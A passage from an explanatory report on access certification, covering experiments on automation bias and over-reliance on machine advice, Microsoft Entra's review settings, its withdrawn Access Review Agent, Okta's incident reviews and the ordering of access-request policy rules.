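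Presets also shift part of the responsibility for wrongful removals from reviewers to whoever chose the presets. In the study by Baumer and colleagues, students removed 13 needed access rights on average when "remove" was preselected, compared with 8 without presets. A campaign log would record all 13 under the reviewer's name, although the extra five probably result from a setting that someone else chose without looking at any employee's case. An organisation that uses presets should therefore record who chose them and why. For an AI agent, the record would need to cover more people, including those who selected its training data and those who decided when it may recommend an approval.

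### What researchers have tested since

No published experiment seems to have repeated the student study or tested how an AI agent's recommendations affect people doing access reviews. The closest follow-up is Thomas Baumer's own dissertation. Baumer (2026) reports in *From Research to Practice*, a summary on the Nexis website, that "identity grids" significantly improved the accuracy and consistency of review decisions. These are presumably tables with employees on one axis and access rights on the other, like the one the 2024 paper uses to display its data. A grid could help a reviewer quickly see when one member of a team has access that none of the others have.

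The summary gives no figures. It describes the design improvements as requiring more of reviewers' time and mental effort, which doesn't fit the 2024 results for presets, so the grids are probably responsible. If so, grids make people think harder and decide better, while presets make the work easier without a measurable gain in quality. Baumer also writes that presets steer decisions towards "more secure outcomes". The 2024 data support this only in that preselecting "remove" led to more removals, some of them wrong.

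The summary also reports that limiting the number of removals helps keep decisions from getting worse. A limit could stop a reviewer from removing all of a department's access. But if there were more excessive access than the limit allowed reviewers to remove, some of it would remain, so a company would need a good estimate of how much to expect.

Larger trials of nudges are possible. *Moving Beyond Passwords* (Reittinger, Glas and Pernul, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 3,680 participants on a commercial healthcare platform, in which well-placed nudges significantly increased the use of passkeys in place of passwords. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the student study. But switching to a passkey is a single choice about one's own account, and nobody else loses access if it goes wrong. A comparable trial of access reviews would need a company willing to give some managers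 worse advice than others, or no advice at all.

Products have moved ahead of the research. Nexis now offers an assistant, NICO, which compares an employee's access with colleagues' access, flags anomalies and gives reviewers, for each line, a recommendation with reasons. It also learns from reviewers' feedback, so it could reinforce any mistakes they let through.

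## Experiments on people checking a machine's advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how people handle a machine's advice in settings other than access reviews. Most participants were students, pilots or doctors, so their error rates can't be applied to managers reviewing access, but the experiments show which mistakes to expect and which remedies have helped.

### Missing what the machine misses

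Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make omission errors when they miss problems the machine doesn't flag, and commission errors when they follow its advice even though better information contradicts it. For example, a manager makes a commission error by following an AI agent's recommendation to remove access an employee still needs, without reading the note that explains why the employee needs it.

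The experiment used a simple flight simulator and 80 students, half of whom had a computerised aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA with matching figures, describes the task in detail. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight short flights. The aid announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

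| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Correct responses when the aid was right, of 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent, of 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |

The aid caused errors that hardly anyone made without it, yet students with the aid did better overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have reduced the total number of correct responses if it had been wrong on more than about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but some are more serious than others in both aviation and access reviews.

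The students underestimated how often the aid gave correct instructions, putting it at about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

The students who followed the computer's wrong advice in the flight task may not have looked at the gauges. Skitka tested this by asking 70 other students to imagine an aircraft in trouble, with the computer blaming one engine and the gauges blaming the other. When the question stated how reliable each source was, the students generally chose the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check the other information, rather than because they see it and dismiss it. The gauges in the flight task were on the same screen as the computer's advice, so putting the evidence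 there isn't enough to make people check it.

Professionals also made these errors. Aviation Today (2000) reported that in another simulation, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other ways to check for a fire. The pilots later said the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

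A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

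Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors who received flawed advice still got about 62 per cent of the affected diagnoses right, even though the advice seriously reduced their accuracy.

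The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than with none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect when 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right on the first ten, which gave it credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

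Other studies found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used specialists doing tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers, who had no stake in the answers and could earn more by finishing quickly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the notes of doctors who had help from a language model couldn't be reliably told apart from other doctors' notes. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, though doctors could still have followed a few wrong suggestions.

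### Better advice, less effort

A reviewer who has learned that an AI agent is usually right has less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Checking takes the person some effort, C, and always reveals the right answer. Without checking, the person follows the machine and is right with probability p. Checking is worthwhile only if 1 − p is greater than C.

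A more accurate machine can lead to worse decisions because people check it less. Suppose a manager finds checking one access right as much trouble as a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. She will check a recommendation that is 90 per cent likely to be right but not one that is 97 per cent likely to be right, and about three in a hundred of the recommendations she doesn't check will be wrong. She would make no errors with a useless machine, because she would always check it, or with a perfect one, even though she would never check it.

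Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold, and the applicants' real test scores were the answer key. Each recruiter worked with an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice round with feedback.

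Recruiters without AI were right 72.3 per cent of the time. An AI that was 85 per cent accurate raised this by about 2 percentage points, and one that was 75 per cent accurate raised it by about 3. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the less accurate AI did better, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

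The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI took about as long, and those with the weaker AI took about ten seconds longer. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made recruiters work harder, while the better AI didn't measurably reduce their effort.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers, that recruiters would have done better on this task by accepting all of the better AI's answers. That AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only about 74 per cent of the time. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the instructions gave the two AIs different verbal descriptions ("very well" and "well") as well as different accuracy figures.

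Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort finds the right answer, but these recruiters couldn't find it from a CV. A manager is closer to the model when she can telephone the payroll team about Dana, and closer to the recruiters when she doesn't understand an access right and has nobody to ask.

### When a human improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The comparisons use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

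| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows explain much of this. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

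In an access review, the manager may be the better judge of some lines and the agent of others. The manager may know that an employee is covering for a sick colleague, while the agent may be better at working out what a cryptically named access right allows. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, though dividing the work by who judges better seems sensible. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

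The AI systems in these experiments date from before mid-2023, and newer ones beat people at more tasks. Later medical research fits the same pattern. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues gave doctors an AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them on several diagnostic measures, though the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

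Combining independent judgements has worked better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different mistakes. The people and AI systems did not check each other's answers. A reviewer who simply follows the agent adds no independent judgement.

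### Which remedies have worked?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations, the most obvious remedy, nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Earlier experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggest that results vary because explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch.

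In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

When the AI was right and a physician was wrong, the physician switched to the AI's answer 77 per cent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34 per cent if none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the AI's answer, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more persuasive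 in other ways.

A reason shown on a review screen could have the same effect. "Used three weeks ago" is true of Dana's payroll access and easy to confirm, but it doesn't show whether she still needs it. A reviewer who checks only that the statement is accurate could approve excessive access, believing they had reviewed it properly.

Warnings help if they include information about the specific case. In a second experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the flight aid, and it made no difference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more informative warning on 72 doctors, again with serious errors in three of six recommendations. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the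 others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two parts of the warning together, so it is unclear whether the traffic light caused the improvement. A similar light for access rights would help only if the models behind it didn't all make the same mistake, for example by relying on the same outdated personnel record.

The evidence on training is mixed. Skitka's second experiment involved 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were also taught about automation bias. Those taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those told that they could verify. Students told that they must verify did not do significantly better, and none of the training reduced omission errors. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of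 training and still did worse with flawed advice, though untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Skitka also found that adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, even though both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. A second sign-off in an access campaign might therefore add less than it seems to, especially if the second approver sees the same recommendation.

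Accountability has helped in some experiments and not in others. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students whom the researchers had made accountable for their performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Recording a manager's name beside each access decision makes her accountable, but she may not feel accountable.

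Asking people to decide before they see the advice has more promising support. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, however. In the dermatology study, all the physicians committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet they abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped.

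Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also means reviewing without help, which defeats part of the purpose of using AI if a manager has hundreds of lines to review. An organisation could ask reviewers to decide first only for high-risk access or a random sample.

A simpler change is to make it easy for reviewers to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A review screen creates the same problem if it lets reviewers approve access with one click but requires a written justification to revoke it.

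### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that people reject. It is easy to calculate from a log, but a low rate can result from either rubber-stamping or good advice.

Suppose an AI agent is right on 99 per cent of lines, and a perfect reviewer is given 84 lines, the average at the telecommunications company discussed earlier. If the errors are scattered at random, there is a 43 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 84) that her list contains none. She would then override nothing, just like someone who approved the whole list without reading it.

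High agreement in medicine can be harmless too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 readings by pathologists with AI assistance. In 82.2 per cent of them, the pathologist had been right without the AI and stayed right. In 9.1 per cent, a wrong diagnosis became right, and accuracy fell in only 0.6 per cent. Comparing the readings with the known correct diagnoses makes it possible to rule out both that the AI hardly mattered and that the pathologists were rubber-stamping its advice. Knowing only how often they changed their diagnosis or agreed with the AI would not be enough.

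A high override rate does not prove that people are reviewing carefully. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode about 15 per cent of the recommendations from the AI that was always right, and every override was a mistake. With the AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, they overrode about 26 recommendations in 100. Their final accuracy of about 74 per cent implies that roughly 8 of those overrides corrected an error and 18 introduced one.

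So the useful question is whether people override the advice when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measured this with two rates:

- adoption of good advice = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all wrong first answers for which the AI was correct
- resistance to bad advice = correct first answers kept / all correct first answers for which the AI was wrong

The physicians scored 64 per cent on adoption (110 of 171) and 65 per cent on resistance (31 of 48). Someone who always followed the AI would score 100 per cent on adoption and 0 on resistance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. To calculate these rates for an access campaign, an organisation would need each reviewer's decision before she saw the advice and a set of lines with known answers. The random samples and planted lines suggested earlier could supply those answers, as long as the organisation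 blocked any access change resulting from a planted error.

### How closely the experiments resemble an access review

Rare errors, long lists and little feedback are typical of access certification with a good AI agent. None of these experiments combined all three.

| Experiment | Decisions per person | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flight task | 100 | 12% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, flawed advice | 6 | 50% |
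| Mammograms | 50 | 24% |
| Recruiters with imperfect AI | 32 | 15% or 25% |

Researchers use so many errors because participants might otherwise see none. If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, most of the doctors in Pakistan would never have seen a wrong one. The recruiters worked harder with the weaker AI, and the flight students made fewer errors if they thought the aid was often wrong, so reviewers who seldom see an error will probably check less. But they will also have fewer wrong recommendations to miss, so they could still make fewer bad decisions overall.

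The flight task is closest to a review list in length, with 100 events, and it included a tracking task that competed for attention as a manager's ordinary work does. But the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, while a manager may have to telephone another department, and the records on her screen may be out of date. Since people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort, the flight task may understate how often busy managers would follow bad advice. On the other hand, managers have days or weeks to decide, and they may have information about their staff that isn't available to any agent.

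The recruiters, like managers, also had limited feedback. They received it on their first 12 applications but not on the 32 that counted. Managers get some feedback, but nearly all of it concerns wrongful removals. A manager could therefore learn to distrust an agent's recommendations to revoke but never find out that some of its recommendations to approve were wrong.

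## Microsoft's access reviews and its withdrawn AI agent

A reviewer can accept all of the software's recommendations with one click, or never open the list. In either case, the outcome depends on settings that an administrator chose before the review began. Microsoft Entra, a widely used service for managing accounts and sign-ins, is a good example because Microsoft documents each setting in detail. For about six months, Entra also had an AI agent that helped reviewers.

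An Entra review usually covers the members of a group or the users of an application. The administrator can assign it to the group's owners, the users' managers, named individuals or the users themselves. Microsoft says Entra takes a snapshot of everyone's access when the review starts, so changes made during the review aren't covered until the next one.

When several people review the same list, the last answer counts. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* gives the example of Alice, who approves a user's access, and Bob, who denies it before the review ends. Entra records Bob's denial because he answered later, even if he knows the user less well than Alice does.

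### What the recommendations measure

Entra can show reviewers a recommendation to approve or deny each user, based on two rules that the administrator can switch on.

One rule recommends denial for anyone who hasn't signed in during the past 30 days. Application reviews count only sign-ins to that application, while group reviews count any sign-in to the organisation's Entra directory. For groups, the rule therefore tests whether someone is still active in the organisation rather than whether they need the group.

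Suppose Dana is still in the payroll group after her move to human resources. She signs in every morning, so Entra recommends keeping her, even if she hasn't opened the payroll system since she moved. It recommends removing a payroll clerk who is on two months' parental leave. Microsoft says Entra calculates each recommendation when the review begins and doesn't update it, so it would still recommend removing the clerk even if they came back on the second day.

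Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) calls the sign-in test a blunt instrument. Many guests from other organisations follow a group's discussions by email and never need to sign in.

Administrators can change the 30-day inactivity period through Entra's programming interface. Microsoft's *accessReviewScheduleSettings resource type* allows any period for groups but no more than 30 days for applications. An accountant who opens a reporting application once a quarter would therefore look inactive about two-thirds of the time.

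Under the other rule, "user-to-group affiliation", Entra calculates each member's average distance from the rest of the group on the organisation chart and recommends denial for anyone unusually far away. In Microsoft's example, Phil works in the personal care division of a cosmetics company and belongs to a group called Fresh Skin. The other three members all work in the cosmetics division, so Entra recommends removing Phil.

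This rule could flag Dana if human resources is far from payroll on the chart. It could also recommend removing a lawyer who belongs to a marketing group because she checks its advertisements. It works only for people with a recorded manager and for groups of up to 600 users. Guests are usually outside the reporting structure, as Office 365 IT Pros point out, so the rule doesn't work for them.

### One click and several stages

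For each user, the reviewer can choose "approve", "deny" or "don't know". If she chooses "don't know", the user keeps the access and the audit log records her choice.

The reviewer can also press "Accept recommendations", which applies to the users she has selected or, if she has selected nobody, to everyone she hasn't yet decided on. She can decide the doubtful cases by hand and use the button for the rest, but she can also press it straight away without checking anyone. Entra's recommendations differ from user to user, unlike the uniform presets in the student experiment.

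An administrator can also divide a review into two or three stages with different reviewers. Each later stage opens when the time for the previous one runs out or the administrator closes it early. The administrator chooses which users go on to the next stage, and for those users the later decision replaces the earlier one.

| Users who go on to the next stage | What the later reviewer can do |
|---|---|
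| Approved | Remove access that the earlier reviewer kept |
| Denied | Keep access that the earlier reviewer wanted to remove |
| Not reviewed, or "don't know" | Decide cases that the earlier reviewer left open |
| Everyone | Change any answer |

Sending only approved users to a later reviewer guards against excessive access, while sending only denied users guards against wrongful removal. Escalating only the unanswered and "don't know" cases saves the later reviewer from checking the rest of the list.

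Microsoft lets the administrator hide earlier decisions from later reviewers so that they decide independently. Reviewers who follow the same recommendation aren't fully independent, but the administrator can switch recommendations on or off for each stage. An organisation could therefore have the first reviewer decide without recommendations and show them only to the second. This resembles asking people to decide before they see a machine's advice, which has shown some promise in experiments.

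### Forty unanswered memberships

The administrator also decides in advance what happens to users whom nobody reviews. Microsoft lists four options for groups and applications:

- "No change" leaves the access as it is.
- "Remove access" takes it away.
- "Approve access" approves it.
- "Take recommendations" follows Entra's recommendation for each user.

For access packages, which are bundles of groups and applications, Microsoft's *Create an access review of an access package in entitlement management* lists the same options except "approve access".

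Suppose a group has 100 members. Its owner approves 54, denies six and doesn't review the other 40. Entra recommends approving 30 of those 40 and denying ten. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that Entra applies the results automatically.

| Setting for silence | Of the 40, how many lose access | Members left | Who in effect decides the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 94 | Whoever let them in originally |
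| Approve access | 0 | 94 | The administrator, for all 40 at once |
| Remove access | 40 | 54 | The administrator, for all 40 at once |
| Take recommendations | 10 | 84 | The recommendation rules, which the administrator adopted |

"No change" and "approve access" leave the same people in the group, but "approve access" should add 40 approvals to the log for members nobody looked at. Anyone who counts approvals to judge how thorough the review was would be badly misled.

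With "remove access", 40 people lose their membership because the owner didn't answer, and six because the owner decided to remove them. If the owner is away and doesn't answer at all, all 100 lose their membership. Microsoft warns about this, and says that "take recommendations" could also revoke all access to a resource. Entra can remind reviewers halfway through the review, but that won't help if the owner is on a long holiday. In September 2025, Microsoft began previewing a way for reviewers to delegate reviews while they are out.

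"Take recommendations" is a compromise whose quality depends on the rules behind the recommendations. If the ten people Entra recommends removing are on long leave and the 30 it recommends keeping include several like Dana, the setting removes the wrong people. Reviewers are also most likely to leave the hard cases unanswered, and a sign-in date is often least informative in those cases.

### Applying the results

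Everyone in the example stays in the group until the review's end date. Microsoft explains that even if a reviewer finishes on the first day of a ten-day review, nothing changes until the ten days are over. She can therefore correct her answers before anyone loses access.

If "Auto apply results to resource" is on, Entra removes the denied users shortly after the end date. If it is off, none of the review's decisions take effect until an administrator opens the finished review and presses "Apply", according to Microsoft's *Complete an access review of groups and applications in access reviews*. If the administrator forgets, all 100 people in the example stay in the group, including the six whom the owner denied.

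In the programming interface, the settings that apply decisions automatically and supply a default decision when a reviewer doesn't respond are both off unless someone turns them on. Together they can remove every member of a group, so this can happen only if someone has chosen to turn on both. That person may have left the company long before a reviewer misses a deadline.

Microsoft advises organisations to begin with a pilot that doesn't apply results automatically, and to list any access they remove so they can restore it quickly. The same guide's sample plan for monthly reviews of access to Dynamics, Microsoft's business software, is much less cautious. Reviewers have 48 hours from notification to respond, and Entra then removes accounts that haven't signed in interactively for 90 days. Reviewers can approve the removals beforehand. Since notification emails can take up to 24 hours to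 arrive, some reviewers may have only a day to object.

The consequences can be more serious for guests. If a review covers only guests, the administrator can have Entra block the denied ones from signing in for 30 days and then delete their accounts from the organisation's directory. This applies even if the denial came from the setting for silence. A guest who takes part only by email could lose her account without anyone deciding that she should:

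1. She doesn't sign in, so Entra recommends denial.
2. The reviewer doesn't answer, so Entra follows the recommendation and blocks her.
3. No administrator notices within 30 days, so Entra deletes her account.

Automatic application can also fail in the other direction, leaving access in place after a denial. Entra can't change the membership of groups that a company synchronises from its own Active Directory servers. Someone who belongs to the reviewed group through another group nested inside it also keeps their access. Entra records the result of applying each decision in a separate field, so an auditor who reads only the decisions could think that access had been removed when it hadn't.

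### How the Access Review Agent worked

Bawa (2025), a product director at Microsoft, announced a preview of the Access Review Agent on 30 September 2025 in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*. Bawa wrote that reviewers rubber-stamp access because they face long lists with little context. The agent was supposed to do the research for them while keeping them in control.

Microsoft's documentation describes how it worked:

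1. Every 24 hours, the agent looked for active reviews that an administrator had flagged for it.
2. It collected up to seven kinds of information, or signals, about each user's access.
3. A deterministic score, meaning one that always gives the same result for the same signals, produced a recommendation to approve or deny.
4. A language model turned the signals into a short written justification.
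5. The reviewer opened a conversation in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, where she could ask the language model about the recommendations.
6. She made the final decision, and Entra submitted it under her identity.

The language model therefore explained recommendations that it hadn't made. Bawa credited the agent with "human-like reasoning", but according to Microsoft's technical account, a scoring formula chose between approve and deny. With a formula, an administrator could expect two users with identical signals to get the same recommendation, which is harder to guarantee when a language model decides. But a fluent explanation can make a weak signal sound convincing, and a reviewer might reasonably assume that the language model had weighed the reasons it gave.

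The signals show what the agent could and couldn't have known about Dana, three months after her move to human resources.

| Signal | What it would show for Dana |
|---|---|
| Sign-in activity | She signs in every day |
| Affiliation with others who have this access | Low, if human resources is far from payroll |
| Whether her account is enabled | Yes |
| Whether her employment has ended | No |
| Whether a workflow for job changes ran in the past 30 days | No, because she moved three months ago |
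| Decisions in earlier reviews | Approved last quarter |
| History of access requests | Not used, because this signal was only for access packages |

Only her low affiliation would clearly count against her. The signal designed for job changes would miss her, and in a quarterly review it would miss about two-thirds of the people who had changed jobs since the last review. Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the weights in the score, so the recommendation could have been to approve or deny her access.

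Last quarter's approval is the most troubling signal because, if Dana's manager gave it without checking the access, it became evidence for approving the access again. This feedback loop, described earlier for software that learns from past approvals, can occur without any training.

By contrast, the employment signal could have helped the administrator at the telecommunications company who unknowingly approved access for two former employees, because the agent's justifications could include facts that reviewers couldn't otherwise see.

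Reviewers could also get conflicting advice, because the agent's recommendations sometimes differed from those on Entra's ordinary review page. A reviewer who noticed the conflict might have looked more closely, but those who worked only in Teams would never have seen it.

### What the agent couldn't do

The agent handled reviews of up to 35 decisions. The limit applied to the whole review, so dividing a longer list among several reviewers didn't help. The agent would have been unable to handle the group of 100, or many of the long lists that Bawa gave as the reason for building it.

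It also couldn't help with:

- reviews with more than one stage
- reviews in which users certify their own access
- reviews in languages other than English
- administrator roles in Entra, roles in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, or groups under the product's extra controls for privileged access

People therefore had to review administrator roles, which carry the most powerful access, without the agent's advice. Microsoft listed this exclusion among the preview's limits and didn't present it as a safety measure.

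Before using the agent to reduce excessive access, an organisation had to give each reviewer an extra access right, the Security Copilot Contributor role, because the Teams conversation opened a session in Microsoft's security assistant. The instructions for removing the agent suggested revoking the role if reviewers no longer needed it.

The agent had its own identity, with permission to read information about users and reviews and to save its recommendations. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to Microsoft's pages, preserves the detailed list of permissions, all read-only. The agent couldn't approve or remove access under its own identity, so a bad recommendation could do harm only if a reviewer followed it.

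### Who the record names

The reviewer's name in the log doesn't show what shaped her decision, with or without an agent. Suppose four managers each have to review an employee like Dana, and all four employees keep their access.

| What happened | Reviewer on record | What shaped the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Manager telephoned the payroll team | Manager | What the payroll team told her |
| Manager pressed "Accept recommendations" | Manager | The sign-in rule |
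| Manager followed the agent in Teams | Manager | The agent's score |
| Manager didn't answer, and Entra took the recommendation | Nobody | The sign-in rule and the administrator's setting |

Entra's records show fairly clearly when a reviewer hasn't responded. Microsoft describes separate fields for the recommendation, the decision, the reviewer and the person who applied the result. If the assigned reviewer hasn't reviewed the access, a string of zeros replaces the reviewer's identifier. In a sample record from Microsoft, the recommendation is "Deny", the decision is "NotReviewed" and the reviewer's identifier is all zeros. An older version of the interface left the reviewer's user name empty when Entra had used the recommendation as the review, according to Microsoft's *accessReviewDecision resource type (deprecated)*.

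The first three rows are harder to tell apart. The fields listed for the current record don't show whether the reviewer used the "Accept recommendations" button. An auditor could compare the recommendations with the decisions, but the manager who telephoned the payroll team might also have made the decision Entra recommended. The decision times help a little. If 60 decisions were recorded at nearly the same time, the reviewer probably submitted them together, but she may have spent an hour on the list first.

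A required justification doesn't settle the matter either, because a manager can copy the reason the software gave her. It would be more useful to record which recommendation she saw, whether she accepted it individually or in bulk, and which settings applied at the time. As with presets, the record should also name who chose the settings.

### The end of the preview and what came after

Microsoft ended the preview on 27 March 2026, just under six months after announcing it, and never made the agent generally available. In its notice, Microsoft cited customer feedback but didn't describe it or mention the accuracy of the agent's recommendations, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that they were bad. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* shows that on 1 April Microsoft deleted the agent's two documentation pages and removed references to it elsewhere.

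Microsoft said it would use the feedback and what it had learned about AI to improve its ordinary access reviews. The main addition since then is the "user-centric" or "catalog" review, which lets managers review their employees' access to many groups and applications together. It was reaching general availability by September 2026, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra Tightens Identity Governance As AI and Shadow IT Risks Grow*.

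According to michev.info's *Catalog access reviews in Entra ID Governance*, Microsoft announced these reviews at its Ignite conference in November 2025. That was four months before it withdrew the agent, so the reviews did not originate as a replacement for the failed agent.

The new reviews could still help with a case like Dana's, because her manager would see the payroll access alongside the rest of her access, where it might look out of place. Microsoft's *Catalog Access Reviews (preview)* also describes an optional later stage for the group's or application's owner, who is more likely to know what the access allows. Entra applies the results automatically on the end date, but someone has to make the changes separately in systems it isn't connected to.

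The simpler recommendations outlasted the agent. Microsoft still tells reviewers that they can accept them instead of deciding user by user.

### How Okta handles urgent reviews

Okta, a rival identity company, uses AI differently, in a special review that an organisation can start after a security incident. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a review of everything one user can access, except one of Okta's own applications. Software ranks each item by its importance and how likely it is to be a problem, and AI summarises the most worrying access. Administrators can turn the summaries off.

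The documentation for these reviews doesn't mention recommendations to approve or revoke, although Okta offers them in its ordinary campaigns. The summary directs the reviewer's attention but leaves the decision to her. She could still miss a dangerous access right if the summary left it out.

Okta's reviewers can revoke access during the review. In an Entra group review, the reviewer can change her answer until the end date, but Entra doesn't remove anything before then. Okta's approach suits a suspected break-in, when ten days is far too long to wait. A mistaken removal can lock someone out during the review, but the same reviewer can restore the access until the review closes.

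## Meta's access agents and OpenAI's automatic reviewer

Access reviews cover rights already granted. When an employee asks for a new right, the company's request policy determines whether software grants it at once, refuses it or sends the request to a person.

ConductorOne's *Policies*, a help page from a company that sells access management software, gives an example with three rules and a baseline for everyone else:

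1. If the user is a contractor, refuse the request.
2. If the user's job title is Designer, send the request to the head of Engineering.
3. If the user works in the Engineering department, approve the request automatically.
4. Otherwise, send the request to the user's manager.

The software reads the rules from the top and acts on the first one that matches, so their order matters as much as their content. ConductorOne explains what happens if someone swaps rules 2 and 3. The table adds another change, moving the contractor rule below the Engineering rule.

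| Who asks | Original order | Rules 2 and 3 swapped | Rule 1 moved below rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer in Engineering | Head of Engineering decides | Approved automatically | Head of Engineering decides |
| Programmer in Engineering | Approved automatically | Approved automatically | Approved automatically |
| Contractor programming in Engineering | Refused | Refused | Approved automatically |
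| Accountant | Manager decides | Manager decides | Manager decides |

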